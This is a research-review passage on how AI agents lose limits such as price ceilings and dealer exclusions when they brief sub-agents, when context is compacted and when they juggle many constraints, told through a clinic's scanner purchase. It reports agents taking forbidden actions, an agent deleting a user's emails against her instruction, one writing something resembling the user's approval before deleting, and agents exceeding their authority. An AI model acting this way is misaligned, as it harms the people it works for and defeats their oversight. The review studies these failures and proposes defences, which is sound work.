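| Executor given a strict authorisation rule | 85.9% | 0% |

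Restoring the permitted alternative also turned it into the handoff's recommended action, which made the right choice easy. But executors took no forbidden actions even when the researchers left the alternative out, so the new recommendation can't explain the whole improvement.

In another test the researchers wrote new handoffs that each restored one missing part. With nothing restored, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 73.4 per cent when the handoff said only that approval was missing, 21.9 per cent when it only named the responsible person, 10.9 per cent when it gave only the permitted alternative, and zero when it gave only the instruction to stop. Mentioning the missing approval did little unless the handoff also made clear that it mattered.

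That result needs adjusting for a price. In the experiment, the forbidden action is an item on a list, such as "send", so an executor can obey an instruction to stop without knowing the reason. In a negotiation, the number itself determines which acceptances are forbidden. "Do not overpay" is an instruction to stop that leaves the agent to guess where. A brief for the clinic's bargaining agent needs the figure as well as the instruction:

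> Do not accept a price above $18,400 for the scanner alone. Only the clinic's manager can raise that figure, and the manager has not done so. If no dealer will sell at that price or lower, stop and report back, and the clinic will lease instead.

Telling the executor to check for authorisation worked almost as well as repairing the handoff, but it left 95.3 per cent of the handoffs damaged. That matters if an agent without this instruction later reads the same text, such as one that prepares the contract from the bargaining agent's brief.

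The check would probably also work less well for prices. An executor can notice that a required approval is missing, but a bargaining agent whose brief allows "some flexibility up to $20,000" already seems to have permission. Checking for permission won't reveal that the orchestrator invented it. The agent would have to ask the manager, or look up the $18,400 in a record the orchestrator had not rewritten.

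### How much of the result carries over

The experiment gives good evidence that rewriting can disable a restriction. Five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced them. By majority vote, they found that 90.45 per cent of the rewritten or partly repaired handoffs no longer blocked the action, compared with 1.61 per cent of those that had kept the blocker's structure. The judges agreed less with the original checker about who was responsible for an approval, so those figures are less certain.

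The rates themselves are harder to use, because the researchers chose rewritings that seemed likely to weaken a blocker and told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as no obstacle. Once a requirement had become a caveat, an executor following these instructions would often go ahead. A bargaining agent with more cautious instructions might stop and ask, although one facing a persuasive seller might not.

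The choice of model also made a large difference. Across all conditions, including the controls, 22.7 per cent of handoffs with GPT-5.4 mini no longer presented the blocker as binding, and no executor took a forbidden action. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in reasoning mode, 64.8 per cent of handoffs no longer presented the blocker as binding, and 58.3 per cent of executors took a forbidden action. Reasoning didn't reliably help. In a smaller set of 68 runs per configuration, GPT-5.4 took no forbidden actions without reasoning but took them in 17.6 per cent of runs with it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did better with reasoning.

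### Details that agents lose without being pushed

*AppSci-Bench* comes closer to measuring how often an orchestrator drops a detail on its own. It examined afterwards why some of the AI agents that models had built for simulated businesses failed, without deliberately damaging any briefs.

The researchers checked 292 builds by seven models for the loss described earlier, in which the orchestrator's message to its coding sub-agent leaves out the name of the data field for uploaded files. In 29 builds, or 9.9 per cent, the orchestrator had the name but never passed it on, and the finished program couldn't read the files. Only three of the seven kinds of task involved uploaded files, and among the 126 builds for those tasks, the rate was 23 per cent.

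The loss rate varied sharply between tasks. Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the 42 builds of an agent that reviews contracts for compliance. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, so the other five models lost it in 24 of their 30 compliance builds. Only one of the 42 builds for summarising customer calls lost it.

The researchers attribute this to where the name appeared. The specification for the customer-call task mentioned the field, but the compliance specification had no section on how the program would receive its files. The orchestrator had the name only in its general instructions, not in the description of the job. By the same logic, the clinic's $18,400 is probably safer in the description of the scanner purchase than in the manager's general note about spending from a week earlier.

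The orchestrator's instructions asked for clear task descriptions and relevant context, but not for exact copies of names. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never failed to read the uploaded files when they worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. The researchers plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file, which would prevent this loss.

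A field name is also easier to overlook than a price. An orchestrator may assume that a competent programmer will work out the name, but it can hardly treat the maximum price as a minor detail. This is a reason to expect prices to be lost less often. However, the audit counts only names that were missing altogether. It can't detect other omitted context, such as business rules or the customer's answers, and the researchers describe most of that loss as hard to measure.

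The strongest models had no losses, which is encouraging but rests on few cases. Opus 5 had only 18 builds in which it could have lost the name. A model that lost the name 15 per cent of the time would still keep it in all 18 builds about once in twenty attempts.

Some requirements never reached the orchestrator. The researchers also found 25 cases in which programs failed to return their answers in the required fields. In 19 of them, the orchestrator had never obtained the field names from the simulated customer, who gave details only when asked. Across the benchmark, the best model drew out 65 per cent of the customer's requirements, compared with 83 per cent for human participants. Similarly, if an orchestrator never asks the clinic which dealers are excluded, it can't include them in a brief.

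### Deciding what each agent needs to know

An orchestrator with several agents also has to decide what information each one gets. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on this with 110 scenarios. Each scenario describes two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. In one version, the model lists the pieces each role needs, and in the other it writes the actual prompts. An answer passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing more.

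The models passed 17.2 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.5 did far better than the rest at 62 per cent. These pass rates are a poor measure of lost limits, because a single unnecessary piece of information is enough to fail, and extra information can leak but doesn't loosen a limit. Models gave out too much very often. In the listing task, the average answer contained more than two pieces that the receiving role didn't need.

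The omissions are more relevant. Every scenario includes some background that several roles need, and Sun and colleagues counted how often 27 of the models left it out in the listing task. The rate was 12.1 to 38.7 per cent for roles that do the work, depending on how the scenario arranged the roles, and 17.3 to 44.9 per cent for roles that review the work.

Like this shared background, a limit that applies to the whole purchase must reach every agent. If the clinic's orchestrator starts three bargaining agents and a fourth agent to check the contract, all four need to know about the excluded dealer. The orchestrator may give the exclusion to the bargaining agents but not to the agent that checks the contract, which is the last one that could catch the mistake.

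Models also mixed up similar instructions meant for different roles. In one arrangement, one pair of roles writes a plan, another pair writes the solution, and each pair has its own instruction about which file to use. The models sent the two instructions to the wrong roles 23.7 and 26.6 per cent of the time. An orchestrator buying a scanner and a printer at the same time could mix up their price ceilings in the same way, and each brief would still look complete.

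These results are only about deciding who needs what, which is one part of writing a brief. Background is easier to dismiss than an explicit maximum, and the models had instructions to give each role only what it needed, which may have encouraged them to leave things out. The researchers themselves decided which role needed which piece. They also didn't run the agents the prompts were written for, so we don't know whether the omissions led to worse work.

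### Several briefs in a row

The clinic's instructions may pass through more than one brief, or an agent may combine several briefs into one. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a piece of information travels in such systems. It has 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. In 232 of them, the researchers gave the first agent a distinctive string, such as "DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5", that the other agents should have passed on unchanged, and recorded the furthest point it reached.

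The average score ranged from 62.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 94 per cent for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The score is the distance a string travelled as a share of the longest possible distance, so a string that got two thirds of the way scores 67 per cent although the last agent never saw it. The share of strings that reached the last agent therefore can't be higher than the average score and may well be lower.

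The arrangement of the agents mattered about as much as the choice of model. With GPT-4.1 mini, the string travelled almost the full distance when the agents had direct links to one another. The score fell to 78 per cent when work branched out from one agent to several, and to 50 per cent when several branches merged. When branches merged, all four models lost the string 1.6 to 5 times as often at each step as in a simple chain.

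Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to the agent where the branches meet, which has to reconcile several inputs and tends to drop information that only one of them contains. In their opening example, one agent passes on the name of a verified software image and another names a different image. The third agent produces a complete, valid configuration that doesn't include the verified image.

The clinic could run into this if one agent records the manager's $18,400 ceiling and another confirms with the finance department that $20,000 is available. An orchestrator that combines the two might write "up to $20,000, confirmed by finance", which omits the manager's ceiling even though both inputs were correct.

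False information also spread. When the researchers gave one agent a false statement, 17.7 to 40.3 per cent of later responses treated it as true, depending on the model. If one agent wrongly believes the clinic has approved a higher budget, the others can't be relied on to question it.

The four models are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may merge inputs more carefully. The researchers designed each task for a particular arrangement, so the arrangements differ in their tasks as well as their links, although the pattern held when they balanced the tasks by subject and difficulty. The string is a reasonable substitute for the digits of a price, since both must be passed on exactly, but it can't show whether an agent also keeps conditions such as "at most" or "for the scanner alone".

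*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* provides some evidence on current models by comparing a single agent with a chain of agents that pass on notes. In each of 56 small games with hidden rules, either one agent took all eight turns or eight agents took one turn each. All six models learned less in the chain. With GPT-6 Astra, the chain learned 19 per cent less than the single agent, and with weaker models it learned up to 48 per cent less.

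Most of the loss for the two strongest models came from writing each note from the previous one. In the ten games where each model lost most, letting the writer read the full record recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with notes still limited to 300 characters. Asking for a more careful or better organised note did little. This suggests that each new brief at the clinic should be written from the manager's original instructions, not from the previous brief.

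The agents in those games had to discover the rules, whereas the clinic's agent is given its limits. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was right in one note was still right in the next 89 per cent of the time, which is the more relevant figure for the clinic. If every handoff carried the same independent risk, only about 56 per cent of such rules would survive five handoffs. The real losses are probably less regular, since some rules are easier to keep than others. The study found no sign that rules about quantities were lost more often than other rules.

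### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to test whether a price limit is preserved when one agent briefs another. The closest example in these studies is a hypothetical one in *AgentCollabBench*, in which the third agent in a chain forgets a $500 budget. There also appear to be no experiments on whether briefs preserve exclusions and deadlines in purchasing, or on the deals agents make using the briefs they receive.

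The real rate for prices could be high or low. A single price is easy to copy, but the clinic has a target, a walk-away price and a total budget within $3,500 of one another. None of the studies tests whether an orchestrator passes on several similar amounts without mixing them up.

An experiment could measure it with instructions like the clinic's. An orchestrator would write a brief with no pressure to shorten it, and the researchers would check whether the brief kept each limit's number, direction and scope, and whether the agent may waive it. A bargaining agent would then use the brief to negotiate with simulated dealers whose final offers are just inside or just outside each limit, such as $18,350 and $18,450 for the scanner. A second bargaining agent would negotiate with the same dealers using the manager's own words. If only the agent with the brief accepted $18,450, the error would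 come from the handoff, but if both accepted it, the error would come from the bargaining agent.

The experiment would need many briefs, because even a rare error matters to a firm that makes thousands of purchases. If an orchestrator lost a limit in 1 per cent of briefs, researchers would have to examine about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss.

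## What happens to limits when a long record is summarised

An agent can also lose a limit without briefing anyone else, through context compaction, in which a summary replaces its long working record.

### How compaction works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). At every step, the agent's software sends the model the record of the task so far, which includes the user's messages, the model's own replies and the results of its actions, such as the text of emails it has opened. The record grows with each step, so the software has to shorten it before it outgrows the window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

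1. The software compares the record's length with a threshold, typically 90 to 95 per cent of the window.
2. Once the record reaches the threshold, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far. Usually this is the same model that is doing the task.
3. The software starts a new record with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that once a summary replaces the record, anything missing from the summary no longer reaches the model. Some agents summarise the record well before the context window is full, because models tend to get less reliable as the text they read gets longer.

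Negotiating with one dealer over one scanner will probably fit in the context window, but a search across dozens of dealers may not. In one test mailbox, 460 emails took up about 157,000 tokens. At that rate, roughly 290 emails would reach a compaction threshold of 100,000 tokens, or fewer if the agent also opened catalogues and warranty documents. The newest models have windows of up to a million tokens, which postpones compaction but doesn't rule it out.

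The summary is in effect a brief from the agent to its later self. An orchestrator that briefs a bargaining agent usually still has the manager's words and can correct a mistake. After compaction, the agent has only the summary, and nothing in it shows that a limit is missing.

### An agent that emptied an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. The database records an attempt to delete emails, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds were deleted.

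Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Ahmed (2026) explains in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the instruction that had worked in the test failed on her real inbox because that inbox was too large. A firm that tests a purchasing agent on three dealers could make the same mistake, because a short trial never reaches compaction.

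Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b and the 460-email mailbox. They asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the record at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message, such as "Keep going", that did not authorise any deletion.

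No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, and only five of the summaries still contained the instruction. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8 per cent). These rates are rough because there were only 20 separate summaries, all from one model.

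The summary prompt had a section headed "Constraints & Preferences", where the instruction clearly belonged. Even when the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, agents deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool.

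### How much of a record's rules survive

Wang and colleagues then ran a broader test with 15 invented rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and an instruction to use metric units. None of them is a price or a budget. The researchers added one rule to the first user message of a long record, had the record compacted, and used another model to judge whether a reader could still recover the rule. The records were chats, tool-using work or online research. On average, 17 per cent of the rules survived, but the rate depended heavily on how the software compacted the record:

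| Compaction method | Tool-using work | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17 per cent is a plain average over eight methods and three kinds of record. The two methods that use no language model to write a summary kept almost nothing. The four set-ups with open-weight models (models anyone can download) averaged 9 per cent, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50 per cent, even though its records were more than twice as long.

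The best summaries of tool-using work kept about 90 per cent of the rules when the record was 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as records grew. Longer records got only slightly longer summaries. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b summarised 10,000 tokens of tool-using work in about 530 tokens, and 100,000 tokens in about 630.

Rules near the end of the record survived better. In the same set-up, 36 per cent of rules survived from the start of a 100,000-token record, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end. When the record was half as long, survival from the start rose to 59 per cent and survival from the end barely changed. Wang and colleagues think this is because the request for a summary comes at the end of the record, so later rules are closer to it. This is bad for limits because a principal usually states them at the start, before the agent has contacted anyone.

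Emphasis helps a little. In that set-up, putting "This is an important constraint:" before the rule raised the rule's survival rate from 24 to 38 per cent. Repeating a rule also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests to fix software. No method they tried preserved more than 28.6 per cent of them. The agents had sometimes repeated a constraint while working, which gave the summariser a second chance to include it.

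### Storing limits apart from the summary

A model can usually follow a rule if it sees the rule after the summary. In a test where the model wrote its own replies and tool calls, it obeyed the rule 31.8 per cent of the time when it had only the summary, and 99.7 per cent of the time when the researchers put the rule after the summary. With the full record, it obeyed 73.4 per cent of the time, so repeating a limit stated long ago works better than keeping the complete record.

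Wang and colleagues use a small model to read each user message as it arrives and copy any lasting constraint to a separate list. At compaction, the software adds the list after the summary, so the summariser cannot drop anything from it. The list captured 90.3 to 95.1 per cent of the rules, depending on the kind of record. On two-choice questions, models chose the permitted answer 93.4 to 96.3 per cent of the time with the list, compared with about 54 per cent with the summary alone. Simply telling the summariser to preserve every constraint kept at most 37.6 per cent of the rules in chat records.

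The clinic would need to adapt this method, because the small model could easily leave out a limit such as "Pay at most $18,400 for the scanner." Its instructions are to skip anything that concerns only the current task, and to record a rule only if it would still apply after the user moved on to something unrelated.

The list also comes only from the user's messages. For a bargaining agent, the user is normally the orchestrator, so if the brief says "around $18,000", the method will preserve that vague wording. The method also adds new constraints to the list, so if the leasing company cuts its rate and the manager lowers the ceiling to $17,440, the list could end up with both figures unless the developer adds a rule for replacing old ones.

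### Real sessions, where more survives

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and the software compacted the record into a summary at least once. They used a model to extract the 269 constraints that users had given before compaction and to check whether the next summary preserved each one. The first model classified 19 per cent as lost, and a second model from another company put the loss at 24.5 per cent.

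Summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They dropped 35.9 per cent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may do or change ("don't touch X"). With the second judge, process instructions were dropped more often than exclusions, but both were still dropped far more often than feature requirements. There were only 39 process instructions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

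The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing what it must not do, although it may do the task wrongly.

An $18,400 price ceiling is both an exact number, which the study classes as a "technical parameter", and a limit on what the agent may do, like an exclusion. Among the constraints that became relevant again after compaction, summaries had dropped 5 of 42 technical parameters, 6 of 25 exclusions and none of 45 feature requirements. A price ceiling may therefore be somewhat less likely to be dropped than a ban on a dealer, but the counts are too small to say by how much.

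A separate experiment in the same study tested whether rules survive repeated compaction. The task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule that disappears rarely comes back. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

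Changing how often compaction happened barely affected how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. A bargaining agent could likewise keep negotiating competently after losing its ceiling, giving the manager no sign that anything was wrong.

### Why one study finds 17 per cent and the other 81

Part of the gap comes from differences between the summarisers. The 17 per cent figure includes methods that keep almost nothing and small models that keep little, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code, a commercial coding tool. The strongest set-up in the first study kept 98 per cent of the rules in research records.

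The two studies also tested different constraints. More than a third of those in the real sessions were feature requirements, which summaries seldom lose. The 15 invented rules were mostly about conduct or style, and the researchers inserted them into unrelated records. A summariser could reasonably consider a request to write numbers as words unimportant when it comes at the start of a long record about other things. The judges in the first study required the summary to state a rule as an instruction, while those in the second also accepted a clear implication.

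The realism of the constraints doesn't explain everything, because the first study's 126 real constraints also fared badly. But the researchers tested those only with open-weight models and the two simpler methods, and each was stated once, at the start of the record.

For an agent running on a strong model, the real sessions are probably the better guide. The relevant figure from those sessions is the loss of more than a third of exclusions, not the overall 19 per cent. Neither study included purchasing, and neither can show how often a commercial bargaining agent would lose a price.

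### Do agents break the rules they lose?

In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. They broke none of the six dropped exclusions that became relevant. The program-building runs were also inconclusive, and most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations in those runs happened before any compaction.

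*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in four simulated jobs, including vendor procurement, using deliberately prepared summaries. The agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the constraints, but did so in 87 per cent of runs when it omitted them. The harm therefore came from omitting the constraints, not from shortening the record.

The two results are compatible because a lost rule does harm only if the agent gets a chance to break it. Half of the constraints dropped in the real sessions never came up again. In bargaining, the buyer's walk-away price comes up with every offer, and the seller has an incentive to ask for more, so bargaining is probably closer to the simulated jobs.

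### The limits most exposed to loss

An agent can sometimes work out a missing instruction from what it has already done. A coding agent that forgets a feature request can read the half-finished program. If the clinic's agent forgets that it is looking for an ultrasound scanner, it can tell from the dealers' quotations. It may also be able to recover the deadline and the warranty requirement if it has asked dealers whether they can have the scanner working by 14 March and whether the warranty transfers.

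The walk-away price can't be worked out from the agent's bids or emails. Suppose the agent has bid $16,500, then $17,200, then $17,600. Those bids fit a ceiling of $18,400, but they fit $17,600 or $25,000 equally well. A sensible buyer doesn't tell the seller its ceiling, so it won't appear in the emails. The total budget can't be worked out either. Only the target is easy to guess, because it was the first bid.

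The banned dealer is harder still to recover, because an agent that obeys an exclusion does nothing, and the record of a dealer it has avoided looks just like the record of a dealer it hasn't reached yet. After a long search, the summary might read:

> Goal: buy a refurbished ultrasound scanner, working by 14 March. Dealer B has come down from $19,900 to $18,900 and is waiting for a reply. Dealers A and C have nothing suitable. Dealer D has not been contacted.

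Every statement in the summary is true, but an agent relying on it could still accept Dealer B's offer, which is $500 above the walk-away price. If Dealer D is the one the clinic refuses to use, the summary has also turned that exclusion into a suggested next step.

Some software saves the full record to a file before summarising it, so the agent can still search for the manager's instructions. But the agent has to suspect that it has forgotten something, and this summary gives it little reason to, because it already has a goal, an offer and a dealer to call.

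Stating the limit more often would help. The bilateral-trade prompt described earlier makes the agent recall its limit before each decision, so $18,400 would appear in the record repeatedly, including near the end, where summaries lose the least. This only works if the software keeps the agent's reasoning. One of the methods Salle and colleagues tested deletes all but the most recent reasoning before it writes the summary, and a private ceiling may appear nowhere else after the manager's first message. It is safer to put the ceiling and the exclusions in the standing instructions, which the software normally carries over unchanged.

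## Why following many limits at once is harder than following each

A deal has to respect all of the clinic's limits, so an agent can be good at following each one and still sign bad deals fairly often, because it has several chances to break one.

### The product rule

The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints an agent meets, and the joint satisfaction rate is the share of cases in which it meets all of them. An agent that keeps five of six limits in every purchase has a per-constraint rate of 83 per cent and a joint satisfaction rate of zero.

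Suppose that failures are independent, so that missing one limit makes missing another neither more nor less likely. The joint rate is then the product of the separate rates. With k limits, each met with probability p, it is

p × p × … × p = pᵏ.

The clinic's manager stated five limits and implied a sixth, that the clinic wants only one scanner. If the orchestrator includes each limit correctly in 98 per cent of its briefs (an assumed figure, since nobody has measured the real one), all six will be correct in 0.98⁶, or 88.6 per cent, of briefs. About one brief in nine will therefore contain an error.

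The bargaining agent still has to follow the brief. If it also follows each limit 98 per cent of the time, there are twelve chances to fail, and all six limits are met in 78.5 per cent of purchases. Adding another agent between the two that rewrites the brief with the same error rate raises the number of chances to eighteen.

| Path of the six limits | Chances to fail | All six intact at 98% each | Rate needed at each chance for 95% overall |
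|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator writes the brief | 6 | 88.6% | 99.15% |
| Bargaining agent also has to obey it | 12 | 78.5% | 99.57% |
| Another agent rewrites the brief in between | 18 | 69.5% | 99.72% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the joint rate for one brief could be anywhere from 88 per cent, if no brief contained more than one error, to 98 per cent, if every error fell in the same few briefs. The rate under independence is therefore close to the lowest possible.

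Errors may cluster. In AppSci-Bench, most of the lost field names came from a single kind of task, and an orchestrator that condenses heavily may drop three limits together. Fewer briefs would then be faulty, but each faulty brief would contain more errors. The calculation also counts only intact limits, so it doesn't measure how many purchases go wrong.

### From one constraint to three

Researchers usually study this by adding constraints to an instruction one at a time, as in the 2023 benchmark FollowBench, which adds up to five. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,245 tasks whose constraints a program can check, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. Each task is a conversation with four to ten user messages. The constraints appear along the way, and the model's last reply has to meet all of them.

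The models met every constraint in 33.4 per cent of tasks with one constraint, 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three. The share of individual constraints they met stayed between 33.4 and 40.1 per cent. Each constraint was therefore about as hard to meet alongside others as alone, but a reply with three constraints had more chances to fail. Strong and weak models declined by similar proportions. With three constraints, most models' success rate was about a third of their single-constraint rate, and only the two Gemini models kept about half.

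These joint rates are higher than the product rule gives. Even at 40.1 per cent each, two independent constraints would both hold only 16.1 per cent of the time, and three would hold 6.4 per cent of the time. The joint rates are higher because successes tend to fall in the same tasks. Suppose a model meets each constraint 90 per cent of the time in easy tasks and 10 per cent of the time in hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Its average is 50 per cent, so the product rule predicts that it will meet two constraints together in 25 per cent of tasks, but it will do so in 41 per cent.

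The researchers also kept only tasks in which a strong model had met all the constraints together in at least one of eight attempts. This removed impossible combinations and may also have helped keep the per-constraint rate flat.

A second set of 1,471 tasks comes closer to the clinic's situation. Its constraints are looser, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope, and models met 90.6 per cent of them. Each task had 6.8 constraints on average, so the product rule predicts that models would meet every constraint in about 51 per cent of tasks. The models did so in 53.0 to 76.5 per cent of tasks, which means even the best model failed nearly a quarter of them.

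### A collapse that follows a smooth curve

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve constraints at once, drawn from 36 kinds that a program can check. In a typical task, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

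With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7 per cent of the time. With eight, they met about 41 per cent of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7 per cent of tasks. With eleven, they satisfied all of them in below 2 per cent of tasks. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50 per cent for meeting every constraint when there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

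The fitted curve has no sudden break, although Vasileva calls the decline a phase transition, a term physicists use for abrupt changes such as freezing. Each extra constraint removes about 31 per cent of the remaining joint success, the pattern that repeated multiplication produces. The success rate on each individual constraint also falls by about 8 per cent of its value with each addition, which makes the curve steeper than it would be if only the number of constraints changed.

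The results roughly fit the product rule, but multiplying the average rates underestimates how often all the constraints are met together. With eight constraints each met 41 per cent of the time, the rule gives full success in fewer than one task in a thousand, far below the observed 5.7 per cent. Part of the gap comes from pooling GPT-5.5 with much weaker models, but there is also a gap within GPT-5.5's own results. In tasks with six constraints, it met 85.8 per cent of individual constraints, for which the product rule gives full success in 40 per cent of tasks. It achieved at least 50 per cent.

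Vasileva also checked directly whether constraints fail together. On a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the two always fail together), the average pair scored 0.067. The most closely linked pairs depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences, so one miscount broke both. The clinic has a similar pair, since an agent that leaves a delivery charge out of its notes may misjudge both the total price and the date the scanner will work.

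The remedies Vasileva tried had small effects, though each test covered only three models. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Giving it a second pass to correct its answer, or five separate attempts, let it handle one or two more constraints. The five attempts gave only about two fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have given, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. An orchestrator that writes the clinic's brief a second time may well leave out the same limit.

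The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, raised its joint rate on the checkable tasks from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent. But in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 older models on maths problems and found that training for reasoning tended to make them worse at following instructions, especially when the reasoning ran long. The best of those models met all its constraints in 50.7 per cent of tasks.

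### Which constraints appear together

Sets with the same number of constraints can differ a good deal in difficulty. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten models on 306 instructions about short videos, with constraints on content, format, style and structure. The rate of meeting every constraint in an instruction fell from 57.1 per cent with two constraints to 7.5 per cent with eight, although only 12 instructions had eight. But Gemini 3 Pro did better with five constraints than with four, because the instructions with four contained more requirements about what happens in the video.

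Some constraints were hard to follow regardless of how many others accompanied them. Models left out content they had been told to exclude only 35 per cent of the time when instructions had up to three constraints, and 53 per cent of the time when they had six or more. Other constraints were harder to follow in longer lists. Models produced the right number of sentences 90 per cent of the time with up to three constraints and 70 per cent of the time with six or more. Length limits conflicted with required content, so models either exceeded the limit to fit everything in or left something out to stay within it.

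In Vasileva's test, models followed simple rules about words most reliably. They avoided a forbidden word about 90 per cent of the time and included all required words 80 per cent of the time, but met all constraints together 43 per cent of the time. Compliance fell fastest for rules that need continuous tracking, such as word counts.

This suggests that some of the clinic's limits will be more fragile than others. Copying "$18,400" into a brief is much like including a required word, and refusing a dealer by name is a little like avoiding a forbidden one. Refusing a scanner whose warranty stays with the previous owner is closer to excluding content, because the agent has to understand the terms of each offer. To stay within the total budget, the agent has to keep a running sum.

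*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks that involve answering questions by calling software tools. Each task combines an average of seven kinds of constraint, including caps on the number of calls, rules about their order and requirements for the final answer. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. Among the limits on resources, the one they exceeded most was the total number of calls, which has to be tracked as a running total. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error, however many attempts it takes. A seller's successive requests for small extras would put similar pressure on the clinic's $20,000.

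GPT-5.2 had the best score when no violations were allowed, 18.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.5 per cent when violations it corrected after an error message were forgiven. Both scores also require the right answer, so they understate how often the models kept the rules. For a purchase, the more lenient score is relevant if software checks the order before it goes out. Otherwise the stricter one is, because an agent can't correct a signed contract by trying again.

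In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in their reasoning modes sometimes rewrote values given in the instructions, and sometimes changed correct values while trying to fix a mistake. Changing values like this would be a serious error in a brief.

### When the constraints cannot all hold

Sometimes no action satisfies the whole list, as when no dealer can provide a working scanner by 14 March for $18,400.

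Xu, Wu and Chang wrote 100 video instructions with hidden conflicts of this kind. Only 60 of the models' 1,000 responses identified a conflict. Of the 152 otherwise sound responses that the researchers examined closely, 60.5 per cent satisfied a convenient part of the instruction and overlooked or broke the rest. In 23 of the 25 cases that clearly set a requirement against a prohibition, the model followed the requirement. An agent that did the same would break a limit to buy the scanner.

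Models don't always break a prohibition when it conflicts with another rule. In Vasileva's impossible tasks, when one rule banned digits and another required them, models usually followed the ban. Neither test gave the models an acceptable way to stop, whereas a brief that names the lease would.

### Constraints that arrive over a long conversation

Principals don't always state their limits together. The manager might mention the price on Monday, the excluded dealer on Tuesday and the warranty after reading a quotation on Thursday. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 1,400 simulated 50-turn conversations, with constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" that every later reply had to obey.

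With a single constraint, the share of correct replies fell by 26 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. With three constraints it fell by 38 per cent when all were given at the start, and by 63 per cent when they were added one at a time. The 63 per cent fall is partly due to the number of constraints, which rose from one to three during those conversations. But even after the third constraint was added, the models did worse than when all three were given at the start. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ended below 60 per cent correct in both settings.

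Xu, Chen and colleagues found no such effect of length in conversations of four to ten user messages, where models kept constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. The problem seems to arise in longer conversations, although the two tests also used different constraints and models.

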